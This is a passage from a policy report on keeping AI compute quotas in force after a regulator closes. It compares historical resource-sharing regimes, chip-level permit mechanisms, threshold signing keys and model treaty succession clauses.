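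Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, rejects the idea that property rights would have worked better than the 1927 act. He argues that this view ignores the constraints decision-makers faced at the time.

Both sides agree that interference became much worse after Hoover stopped enforcing, but they disagree about why he stopped and what should have followed. Hazlett is persuasive about the motives of the large stations, but Oak Leaves is a weak basis for a whole system because it was a single ruling by a state trial judge about two stations in the same city. At night a strong signal can travel hundreds of miles, so a station might have had to sue competitors in several states, where judges could have ruled differently. Congress ended the experiment within weeks, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

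Oak Leaves shows that a court can protect an old assignment without the regulator that made it. WGN could point to a frequency it had used publicly and to listeners who could no longer hear the station, but a company with an unused compute quota would have neither.

### How the three compare with compute

| | Central Asian rivers | Mackerel | US radio | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | high at canal intakes | quotas are public; catches become known later | immediate interference | low for small sites |
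| Physical control | basin agencies hold intakes, upstream states hold dams | each state controls its boats and ports | almost none after July 1926 | varies with who runs the chips |
| Newcomers | Afghanistan | Iceland, then others | almost 200 stations | new laboratories and countries |
| Renegotiating the shares | expensive, so rarely tried | tried every year without a full deal | imposed by Congress | untested |

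Interference between radio stations was easy to detect but hard to punish. A quick response to breaches is one of the main conditions for a quota to hold without fines, and stations could hear an intruder at once. But a broadcaster that jammed an intruder would have ruined its own programmes as well, and with more than 500 stations, most had no reason to punish an intruder in another city. The new stations also had no existing frequency to lose. Better monitoring of compute would likewise do little by itself if the other quota holders could not punish a breach.

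Physical control explains more of the difference between the cases. Limits in Central Asia have held best at canal intakes, which governments can measure and close. They have held worst at Toktogul, where Kyrgyzstan runs the dam and also has the strongest reason to change when water is released. Shared supercomputers are like the canals, because users depend on an operator for access. A laboratory that owns its chips is more like Kyrgyzstan, because it doesn't need anyone else to give it access.

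Newcomers caused trouble in both cases that broke down, and one may do so on the Amu Darya. None had accepted the old shares, and most had good reason to think them unfair. A compute agreement between the United States and China would face the same problem if a third country built large data centres. It would help to set aside a reserve for newcomers at the start, when everyone still expects it to be small. The treaty could also specify how existing holders' shares shrink once the reserve runs out.

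Dividing the river again would force governments to decide which farms lose their water, so they have mostly kept the Soviet figures. Mackerel shares are easier to reopen because boats can fish elsewhere or catch other species, and the mackerel have moved. Compute quotas are probably more like mackerel shares. Holders' needs and the technology both change within a year or two, so someone will nearly always have a reason to demand a larger share. The talks would also give laboratories an incentive to buy as many chips as possible before the shares are fixed, similar to the incentive the European fishing industry complained of.

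Central Asia is the most encouraging of the three cases but perhaps the least like compute. The amount of water in its rivers doesn't double every year or two, and a country needs decades of construction to use much more of it. The region also had only five governments to satisfy, each with canals and farms already built around its share. Its example is most relevant to a group of countries that share a single data centre.

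Radio is the better comparison for a national system of licences held by many companies. If a court found that a compute regulator had no authority, the first companies to exceed their quotas might be small entrants with little to lose, followed by established ones that didn't want to fall behind. But the pressure to restore the quota could be much weaker than it was in radio. Radio interference ruined broadcasts for everybody, which gave broadcasters and listeners a shared reason to want a new regulator within months, whereas a laboratory that exceeds its compute quota doesn't stop its competitors' chips from working.

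An international compute quota would probably fail as the mackerel quotas have. Governments could keep endorsing a worldwide limit and enforcing their own national quotas, even as those quotas together exceeded the limit by a third. This might be tolerable for a while if the quotas covered the chips a country may hold, but it would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to keep total compute below a dangerous level, even though no country had broken a quota it recognised. A cap on the size of each training run avoids this problem because it does not have to be divided among countries.

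## Control through chips and their supply

Central Asia's old water limits have held best where an agency can close a gate. Compute could be limited in two similar ways. A few firms, and the governments with power over them, already control the supply of new chips, and engineers have proposed chips that stop working without a current permit. Either form of control could outlast the regulator that set a quota, but the quota would then depend on whoever holds that control.

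### A few firms and their governments

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on TSMC for fabrication and packaging, on three firms for memory and on ASML for lithography machines. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023. A government could therefore restrict them with little effect on the chips in phones or cars.

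The United States has the widest reach over this supply. It has direct authority over Nvidia, and it applies its export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If an international regulator closed, the United States could keep enforcing the quotas alone.

Suppose the United States, China and three other countries had each agreed to buy no more than a million H100-equivalents a year. After the regulator closed, American officials could go on refusing exports to any country that had reached its million, so buyers might notice little change at first. But the quotas would now be American export policy, even if the numbers stayed the same for years. Nobody outside Washington would be checking the American share, so American companies could buy two million. Officials could also let an ally exceed its quota, or block all exports to a rival that the agreement entitled to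 a million.

Other governments could also restrict supply. Taiwan could hold up chip fabrication, and South Korea could hold up much of the memory. The Netherlands could refuse to let ASML sell new machines, which would limit future factories more than existing ones. Any of these governments could reduce a country's supply, but none could guarantee that the country received its full quota, so control over supply is much better for preserving a quota as an upper limit than as a guaranteed share.

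### Installed chips and new factories

A supplier can withhold only chips it hasn't yet delivered. Companies already own about 20 million frontier AI chips, which will keep running whatever happens to exports.

A company with 10,000 H100s that could not buy more chips would fall behind slowly. If chip performance keeps doubling every 1.9 years, then in just under four years its chips would be about a quarter as fast as new ones. But even in 2030, those chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP within days.

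New producers are the other source of pressure. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari collects conflicting assessments of its progress. One author places Chinese manufacturing generations behind in the most advanced lithography, another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs, and a third thinks self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry.

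This gives a supplier state some reason for restraint. Countries that thought an old quota gave them their fair share would have less need for their own chip factories than countries that thought the supplier was using the quota against them.

### How a chip could check its own permit

The second gate would be in the chip itself. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version of offline licensing, an idea from earlier work on chip security. It uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The regulator signs permits with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

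1. The manufacturer stores the regulator's public key in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the chip.
2. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator returns a signed permit for that chip, with a serial number and an allowance of work.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and whether it has used the permit before. If everything is in order, it records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
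4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts until the owner supplies another valid permit.

The allowance could be a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example is a permit for 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so in continuous use it would exhaust the permit in a little under a week.

The chip never has to be online, because the owner can carry the permit to it on a storage device. Permission has to expire by itself because, as Petrie argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), no one can reliably send a stop order to an offline chip in an unknown building.

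This later design would spread thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip. Each block would start with an allowance of zero at power-on, check its own permits, and halt a small but essential part of the chip's work when its allowance ran out. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip.

### The day the signing authority closes

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips on 30-day permits, with renewals spread evenly over the month. The authority closes on 1 March and signs no more permits.

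If the chips are fail-closed, about 333 stop each day, half have stopped by 16 March, and the last stops on 31 March. With seven-day permits, more than 1,400 would stop each day and all would be idle within a week. Three-month permits would give everyone until the end of May to find a replacement authority, but they would also let a company ignore a new rule for up to three months during normal operation.

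The chips in this example would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. The greater harm would be to the people who relied on them, because chips used to read hospital scans would stop along with any used in forbidden training runs. If somebody had also destroyed the private key, no successor could restart the chips. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Even with a backup, any government that could delay the reopening would have enormous power over the others.

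If the chips are fail-open, nobody loses a service, but every limit on the chips disappears. A site with 10,000 H100s could start a run above the cap the day the regulator closes. Companies that wanted to exceed their quotas would also have a strong reason to lobby to close it.

A more basic problem with fail-open permits is that a chip without an internet connection cannot detect whether the regulator has closed or has refused a renewal. If the chip runs freely when the regulator closes, it also runs freely when the regulator refuses a renewal, so refusing a renewal does not restrict it. A regulator that wants its chips to keep running after it closes should make them fail-closed and sign a final permit with no limit before closing.

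One compromise between stopping a chip and letting it run freely is to slow it down. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its permit expires. A site of 10,000 H100s would then have the computing power of 100. Running at half of that reduced peak, it would still reach 10^24 FLOP in under eight months, while a site of 1,000 would need more than six years. A fixed percentage is therefore too generous to the largest sites and needlessly harsh on small ones.

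*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a better fallback. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. When a permit expired, the chip would revert to baseline rules that always allowed small clusters and certain approved jobs, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. The hospital could keep reading its scans while large training runs stopped. But nobody could force owners to update the baseline rules, so any mistake in them would be very hard to correct.

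### Sharing the key

If one authority holds the only signing key, every chip can stop working when that authority closes. A threshold signature spreads this risk across *n* parties. Each holds a share of the key, and any *k* of them, but no fewer, can together produce a valid signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same project as the sealed-case design, describes another method with much the same effect. The device stores a separate public key for each party and accepts an update once it has counted *k* valid signatures from different parties.

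Suppose five governments share the authority and any three can sign, an arrangement known as 3-of-5. If two governments leave, the other three can still renew every permit. If a third leaves, the remaining two cannot renew any, and fail-closed chips stop as their permits expire. Any three governments can also change the quotas, even if the other two object.

The table compares this with two alternatives. The last column assumes that each government has a 10% chance of leaving over some period, independently of the others.

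| Rule | Departures that renewal survives | Governments needed to change quotas | Governments needed to block a renewal | Chance that renewal becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 41% |

The real risk for 3-of-5 is probably well above 0.9%, because governments often leave an agreement over the same dispute.

The 2-of-5 rule is the hardest to shut down but the easiest to misuse. Two governments could raise their own quotas, and another two could sign a different set the same day. Under 3-of-5, any two groups of three share at least one member, so conflicting quotas would require some government to sign both. The 5-of-5 rule protects each member from changes it doesn't want, but it lets any member stop all the chips by withholding its signature.

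The parties could use different voting rules for different decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that new rules should need approval from all the governments, while extending the current ones should need only a majority. This amounts to a rollover rule built into the hardware, and it would prevent any single government from shutting down the chips by refusing to negotiate.

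But if one government left for good, the others could renew the existing rules but not change them. A training cap would stay where it was while algorithms improved. The five governments could avoid this by letting any four replace a missing member, since *Technical Options* allows an update to change who may sign. The paper also suggests that small changes within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than a new set of rules. Three governments could then lower the cap each year, and only a change outside the range would need all five.

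Major powers would probably insist on a veto over new rules. *International Security Applications* gives the example of a coalition that writes a rule to slow a type of chip used mainly by one country. It also warns that if only three blocs hold keys and renewal requires two of the three, any two could threaten to let the chips lock unless the third met their demands.

### What exists so far

No government could rely on these chip designs today. The reviews from 2025 and 2026 describe some working components, but no complete system for enforcing a quota.

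| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use | export controls; cloud companies' power to cut off customers; chips that start only with firmware signed by the manufacturer; Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features for customers who buy a licence |
| Prototype | tests of an AI model that keep the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer |
| Proposed, still needs research | tamper-resistant metering of a chip's work; hardware-enforced permits and off-switches; the sealed second processor |
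| Proposed, no prototype | a training run that starts only when several governments have signed for it |

Cloud companies' power to cut off customers is the most useful of these for now. A company that rents out chips could keep applying an old quota after the regulator closed, but would do so only while its own government or commercial interests gave it a reason to.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a rough firmware version of permits in three months and a sturdier one in six. He also inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Two years later, Ansari still lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research. They differ partly because Petrie was describing a minimal version that would be open to physical attack, while Ansari is asking what a treaty could depend on.

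Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough chips. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include them. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the second processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button", but acknowledge that mechanisms requiring hardware changes may not be ready to deploy.

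Many chips now in use would remain outside any such system. Nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip, so that design could not cover the 20 million already sold. A firmware update could reach some of them, but only those that can reject altered or outdated firmware and whose owners agree to install it. Installing the second processor would require physical access to each data centre. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these controls, so each year of delay leaves more of them in use.

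A closed regulator could not order anyone to install an update. For a quota to rely on permits after that, the permit system must already be running on most of the relevant chips when the regulator closes.

### Sovereignty, security and abuse

A country that imported permit-controlled chips would let foreigners decide whether its companies, hospitals and armed forces could use their own computers. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual comparison, works with the consent of its members and can't switch off a reactor remotely.

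Supporters reply that several governments could share the key, with smaller states jointly holding one share. This would protect a country from any single government, but a country outside a 3-of-5 group would still depend on three foreign governments. Baseline rules are a better answer because they would guarantee such a country some computing power whatever the signers did.

The security objection is that owners keep the chips in their own buildings, and some owners are governments with advanced laboratories. Researchers have not yet shown that any of these designs would withstand tampering by such an owner. Ansari replies that the controls needn't be unbreakable, but should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leave evidence of tampering that inspectors could later find if a government cheated. That is reasonable while inspectors are at work, but after the regulator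 has closed, the evidence is of little use unless somebody else has the right to look for it.

Whoever holds the key could also abuse it, for example by refusing renewals to a political opponent's company. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". To reduce it, they would require several major states to approve every rule and, ideally, apply the same rules to everyone instead of judging each owner separately. They also describe a version that can verify how chips are used but cannot stop them. This would give governments no new power to coerce, but a quota without a regulator would then depend on chip owners' willingness to comply.

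Sharing the key also offers less protection as governments leave. In a 3-of-5 group with all five members present, blocking a renewal takes three members. Once two have left, any one of the remaining three can block it alone, and chips in the two departed countries still need the remaining members' signatures. Those countries could escape the control only by making or buying chips without it, which Petrie and colleagues expect a chip-producing state to be able to do gradually. The group would therefore need to replace a departing member quickly, while enough governments remained to approve the replacement.

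## Handing allocations to a successor

A compute regulator can hand over its work most easily while it is still open. Once it closes, its staff and budget are gone, and there may be nobody with the authority to sign the transfer. A successor needs the legal power to issue, refuse and change quotas, an up-to-date register, staff who understand it, and money to pay them.

American research computing moved its entire allocation system to a new programme in 2022. International drug control moved most of its system to successor bodies during and after the Second World War. When CoCom, the Western export-control committee, closed in 1994, its members kept the rules but lost the power to veto each other's exports.

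### From XSEDE to ACCESS

For 11 years, a US programme called XSEDE awarded researchers time on supercomputers around the country. Its funder, the National Science Foundation (NSF), replaced it with ACCESS on 1 September 2022. Researchers had usable compute quotas throughout the transition.

The NSF posted its call for a successor to XSEDE on 26 January 2021, 19 months before the switch (NSF, 2021). XSEDE updated a preliminary transition plan that same month, before the NSF had chosen the new teams. XSEDE later worked with those teams on a detailed plan that set out which services would transfer and which would end. The new teams' funding started in spring 2022, so the two programmes overlapped for several months.

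Researchers mostly wanted to know what would happen to their existing time. At a public meeting in June 2022, most questions came from people who already had allocations, according to ACCESS. That August, ACCESS (2022) told them that it and the organisations running the machines would honour all XSEDE awards until they expired. The promise included awards that XSEDE's review committee had not yet made, for projects starting on 1 October.

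Unused balances carried over too. In *Bridges-2 and the transition from XSEDE to ACCESS*, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center assured users of its Bridges-2 machine that their computing time, storage and expiry dates would stay the same. A group that had spent 60,000 of its 100,000 units by the end of August could therefore spend the other 40,000 in September, and only had to log in differently.

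The handover was most awkward for researchers whose awards ran out on 31 December, because XSEDE's last application round had run from 15 June to 15 July (insideHPC, 2022) and the new programme was only just starting. ACCESS therefore held a "bridge" review that autumn under XSEDE's old guidelines. Before it closed, XSEDE also worked through the smaller requests still waiting for a decision, according to a notice that ACCESS (2022) sent to the machines' operators.

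ACCESS changed the unit for new awards to ACCESS Credits, a common currency that researchers exchange for time on a particular machine at a rate its operator sets (Boerner, Deems and colleagues, 2023, *ACCESS*). *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) defines one credit as equivalent to one processor-hour on Expanse, a machine in San Diego.

A new unit can shrink a quota without anyone announcing a cut. If an operator raised its rate from 1 credit an hour to 1.25, a balance of 100,000 credits would cover 80,000 hours instead of 100,000. Operators can also modify or decline an exchange, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. Old awards avoided the problem because they kept their terms until they expired. White and colleagues show them shrinking steadily over the next 16 months while the new kinds of award grew. A successor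 to a compute regulator could likewise leave existing quotas in H100-equivalents and use a new unit only for new ones.

The usage records survived almost completely when ACCESS replaced XSEDE. The database goes back to January 2004, before XSEDE existed, and ACCESS introduced a tool that reported usage under both programmes. But ACCESS made academic status optional on its registration form, where XSEDE had required it, so White and colleagues could no longer properly track how much computing graduate students did. This gap matters little for research computing, but if a compute regulator's successor dropped the field that links a subsidiary to its parent company, one company could hold several quotas without anyone noticing.

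This handover was about as easy as one can be. The NSF paid for both programmes. Neither programme owned the supercomputers, and most of the same institutions ran them before and after the switch. Researchers had nothing to gain from a gap between the programmes, because their quotas gave them access to machines they couldn't otherwise use. By contrast, a laboratory whose quota stops it from buying more chips might gain a great deal from a gap, and an international regulator's main funders might be the governments in dispute.

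### Paying the old operator to stay

ACCESS now faces its own handover, as its awards end on 30 April 2027. According to ACCESS's minutes of a meeting with the NSF, *2026-06-01* (2026), the NSF had not announced a new operator 11 months before that date. The NSF said it intended to fund the programme's key parts for one more year, and asked each team to list the work essential to the transition and estimate its cost. It advised the teams not to wait until the end of the award, because extra funding was taking longer to approve.

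The outgoing body would act as its own interim operator. Its staff already have the register and know how to use it, which is an advantage. This arrangement wouldn't work if the members had closed the regulator because they no longer trusted it.

The NSF has also made a handover plan a condition of new funding. Its pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has given more than 800 research projects access to computing and other resources since 2024. When the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, it required the winner to plan how it would take over the pilot teams' work. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the five-year, $35 million award (SDSC, 2026).

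A less orderly transfer may be under way at a supercomputing centre in Wyoming. Bravender (2026), in *Science agency to ditch supercomputing center*, reported that the NSF would transfer the centre to another operator while the Trump administration worked to dismantle the centre's parent organisation. The announcement gave few details, so users had little information for planning.

### Drug estimates in wartime

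Under a 1931 convention, governments told the League of Nations each year how much morphine, cocaine and other controlled drugs they needed for medicine and science. Each estimate worked rather like an import quota. If shipments to a country exceeded its estimate, the League's Permanent Central Opium Board notified the other governments, which had to stop approving new exports to that country for the rest of the year, with narrow exceptions.

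A separate Drug Supervisory Body examined the estimates. If a government didn't send one, the Supervisory Body could write one for it, even if that government had never joined the convention, so a country couldn't avoid its quota by refusing to file. Four organisations each appointed one of the body's members, so it didn't depend on any one of them.

In 1941, with Axis-controlled territory around Switzerland, the two bodies moved part of their work from Geneva to Washington, although the United States had never joined the League. The Supervisory Body kept publishing annual estimates through the war and could make its own estimates for governments that sent none.

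In December 1946, after the League had dissolved, governments signed a protocol that transferred its drug-control work to the United Nations. The protocol kept most of the old conventions and replaced the League's institutions in the text with new ones. The drug treaties therefore named the League's successor, whereas judges considering South West Africa four years later had to infer one. The estimates system still operates today, under the International Narcotics Control Board.

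This is good evidence that an international register can move to another continent during a war. It is weaker evidence that countries will accept limits they dislike, because governments chose their own estimates and the Supervisory Body could not reduce them without the government's consent.

The power to fill in missing figures would be useful for regulating compute. If a country stopped declaring its chips, the successor could estimate its total from chipmakers' sales records and count that against the country's quota. The country could correct the estimate by declaring what it had. This would work less well for a country that made its own chips, because its manufacturers could withhold their records too.

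### CoCom's rules without its veto

CoCom was an informal committee in Paris that restricted sales of military and advanced civilian technology to the Soviet bloc and China from about 1950. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. It had no treaty, so each member enforced the common lists of restricted items through its own export laws. But a member needed the committee's approval to sell a listed item to a target country as an exception, and any other member could block the sale.

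The members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994 without a replacement ready, and agreed to keep applying its lists under national law in the meantime. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which took over coordinating export controls, began work in July 1996 with 33 countries. The lists stayed in use for more than two years without a committee because national officials had always done the licensing.

Members lost their veto over each other's exports when CoCom ended. Under Wassenaar, each government decides for itself what to export. Members share information about the sales they refuse, and for some items a government must tell the others if it approves a sale that another member has recently refused. In early 1994 the United States could block a French export of a restricted computer to China, but three years later it could only object. The veto would have been hard to keep anyway, because Russia had joined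 the new arrangement and would have gained a veto over American exports.

Individual countries also began to set more of the limits on computers themselves. Regulators measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In early 1994 the United States raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. In January 1996, before Wassenaar had started work, the United States introduced its own system of country groups. In the group that included Russia and China, military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000.

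Computers were getting faster throughout this period, and the first increase came before CoCom closed, so its closure can't explain all of the loosening. But after March 1994 no other government could veto what the United States sold. If a compute regulator closed and its members kept the old quotas in national law, each could similarly revise them alone later.

### What AI treaty drafts provide

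Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, existing thresholds stay in force if the Executive Council deadlocks. The Council, which would begin with the United States and China, decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if the two disagree. The head of the treaty's technical body may change a training cap immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so one member's veto is enough to restore the old cap.

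The draft has weaker provisions for a deadlock over the institution itself. The Council appoints the head of the technical body for four years, adopts the budget and decides how much each member pays. If these decisions also need consensus, as they appear to, either country could deprive the body of a head or a budget without withdrawing from the treaty. The article that sets up these institutions does not provide for an acting head or for carrying over the previous year's budget.

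Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would stop first. Each needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. If either government recalled its inspectors, nobody could lawfully start such a run in any member country.

The register would be easier to preserve if the technical body closed. The body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including declarations, inspection results and registers, so each government would already have a complete copy. The other members would have to trust whichever government they asked for the data.

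The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A country may leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must give the technical body 12 months' notice. During that year it must move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. This would be difficult to enforce against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention tougher options, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

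The withdrawal rules don't cover how a two-member Council would work after one member left, or who would receive notice if the technical body had already closed. The articles on governance, revision and withdrawal also name no successor. The Council could quickly amend them to name one, because its amendments take effect as soon as its members agree, and other countries can only make recommendations. But it would have to do so while the United States and China were still cooperating.

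Scher and colleagues cite a useful precedent in a footnote, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which also had no end date. In 1994, governments signed a new agreement that incorporated its trade rules and created the World Trade Organization to administer them. An AI treaty could likewise keep its limits and replace its institutions.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would check and certify countries' regulation of advanced AI. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. If the agency closed, no new country could qualify, and certified countries could keep importing only while their certificates remained valid. The agreement creating the agency would need to keep certificates valid for a fixed period after a closure and let another body renew them.

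### A model sequence of clauses

A compute treaty could combine these precedents in five clauses.

1. **Notice.** A government that intends to leave or stop funding the regulator must tell every other member 12 months in advance. The regulator then does a full count and gives each member a copy of the register. The later clauses also take effect if the regulator makes no quota decisions for 60 days, since a body can stop working without announcing it.
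2. **Rollover.** The last agreed quotas stay in force when the regulator closes, and any training cap keeps falling on its published schedule. Holders may buy chips within their quotas without a new licence until somebody can issue one, but must report each purchase to all members.
3. **Interim operator.** A body named in the treaty starts work within 30 days, using a year's budget that members have already paid into a separate account. It can count chips, renew permits and report breaches, but it can't raise anyone's quota.
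4. **Named successor.** After 12 months, the regulator's full powers pass to a permanent successor, including the right to change the numbers. Members can choose a different successor by a four-fifths vote, but if they can't agree, the one in the treaty takes over.
5. **Renegotiation.** Members must agree on new shares within three years of the closure. If they miss the deadline, a formula begins to change the old ones.

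The treaty could prevent a rush to buy chips by dividing annual quotas into monthly ones during the notice and interim periods. The table gives the example of a company with a quota of 12,000 H100-equivalents a year.

| Date | What happens | What the company may buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | a government gives notice | 1,000 a month |
| 1 January 2031 | the regulator closes and quotas roll over | 1,000 a month, reported to all members |
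| by 31 January 2031 | the interim operator starts | 1,000 a month, checked by the operator |
| 1 January 2032 | the successor takes over | 12,000 a year until the successor changes the quota |
| 1 January 2034 | the deadline for new shares | its new share, or the old one reduced by the formula |

The interim operator is the hardest part to arrange. The regulator's own technical staff would be the quickest choice, as with ACCESS, but a government that had lost confidence in them might refuse to let them in. A national agency would be ready sooner than a new international one, but rival countries would suspect it of favouring its own country's companies. A joint team from several members is probably the best compromise. If the quotas depend on permits in the chips, the team would also need enough of the shared signing keys to renew those permits.

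None of these clauses could stop a major power that had decided to leave and accept the consequences. They would help most when members still wanted the limits but had run out of money, failed to agree on a director or lost faith in the institution. CoCom's members were in a similar position in 1994, when they still wanted many of the controls but had no new body to coordinate them.

### The objection that old shares are unfair

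The first quotas would probably reflect who had the most chips when governments negotiated them. A country with few data centres in 2027 might receive a small share and still have it in 2034, even if its industry had grown tenfold. Rollover would also give the largest holders a reason to delay the talks.

If the quotas expired, the companies with the most money and the best relations with chipmakers could buy chips the fastest, and smaller countries might well fall further behind. For the first year or two, even an unfair limit on the largest holders is likely to be better for everyone else than no limit.

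The objection is much stronger over a longer period, which is why the shares need a formula as well as a deadline. Suppose that after a missed deadline each quota shrinks by 10% a year, and the difference goes into a reserve for newcomers and countries with small shares. After three years the company's quota would be:

12,000 × 0.9^3 ≈ 8,750 H100-equivalents a year

If all the original quotas had added up to a million, the reserve would hold 271,000. The large holders would lose some of their quota every year they refused to negotiate. Countries that expected to draw on the reserve would have a reason to stall, but they would gain slowly at 10% a year, and a negotiated share could give them more and sooner.

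A cap on training runs can preserve an old advantage even though it has no shares to reopen. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, countries could keep using existing AI models, including some trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but a newcomer could not train a model with that much compute. Raising the cap for newcomers would defeat its purpose. Giving them access to the existing models would be safer, and the treaty could require the models' owners to provide it on fair terms.
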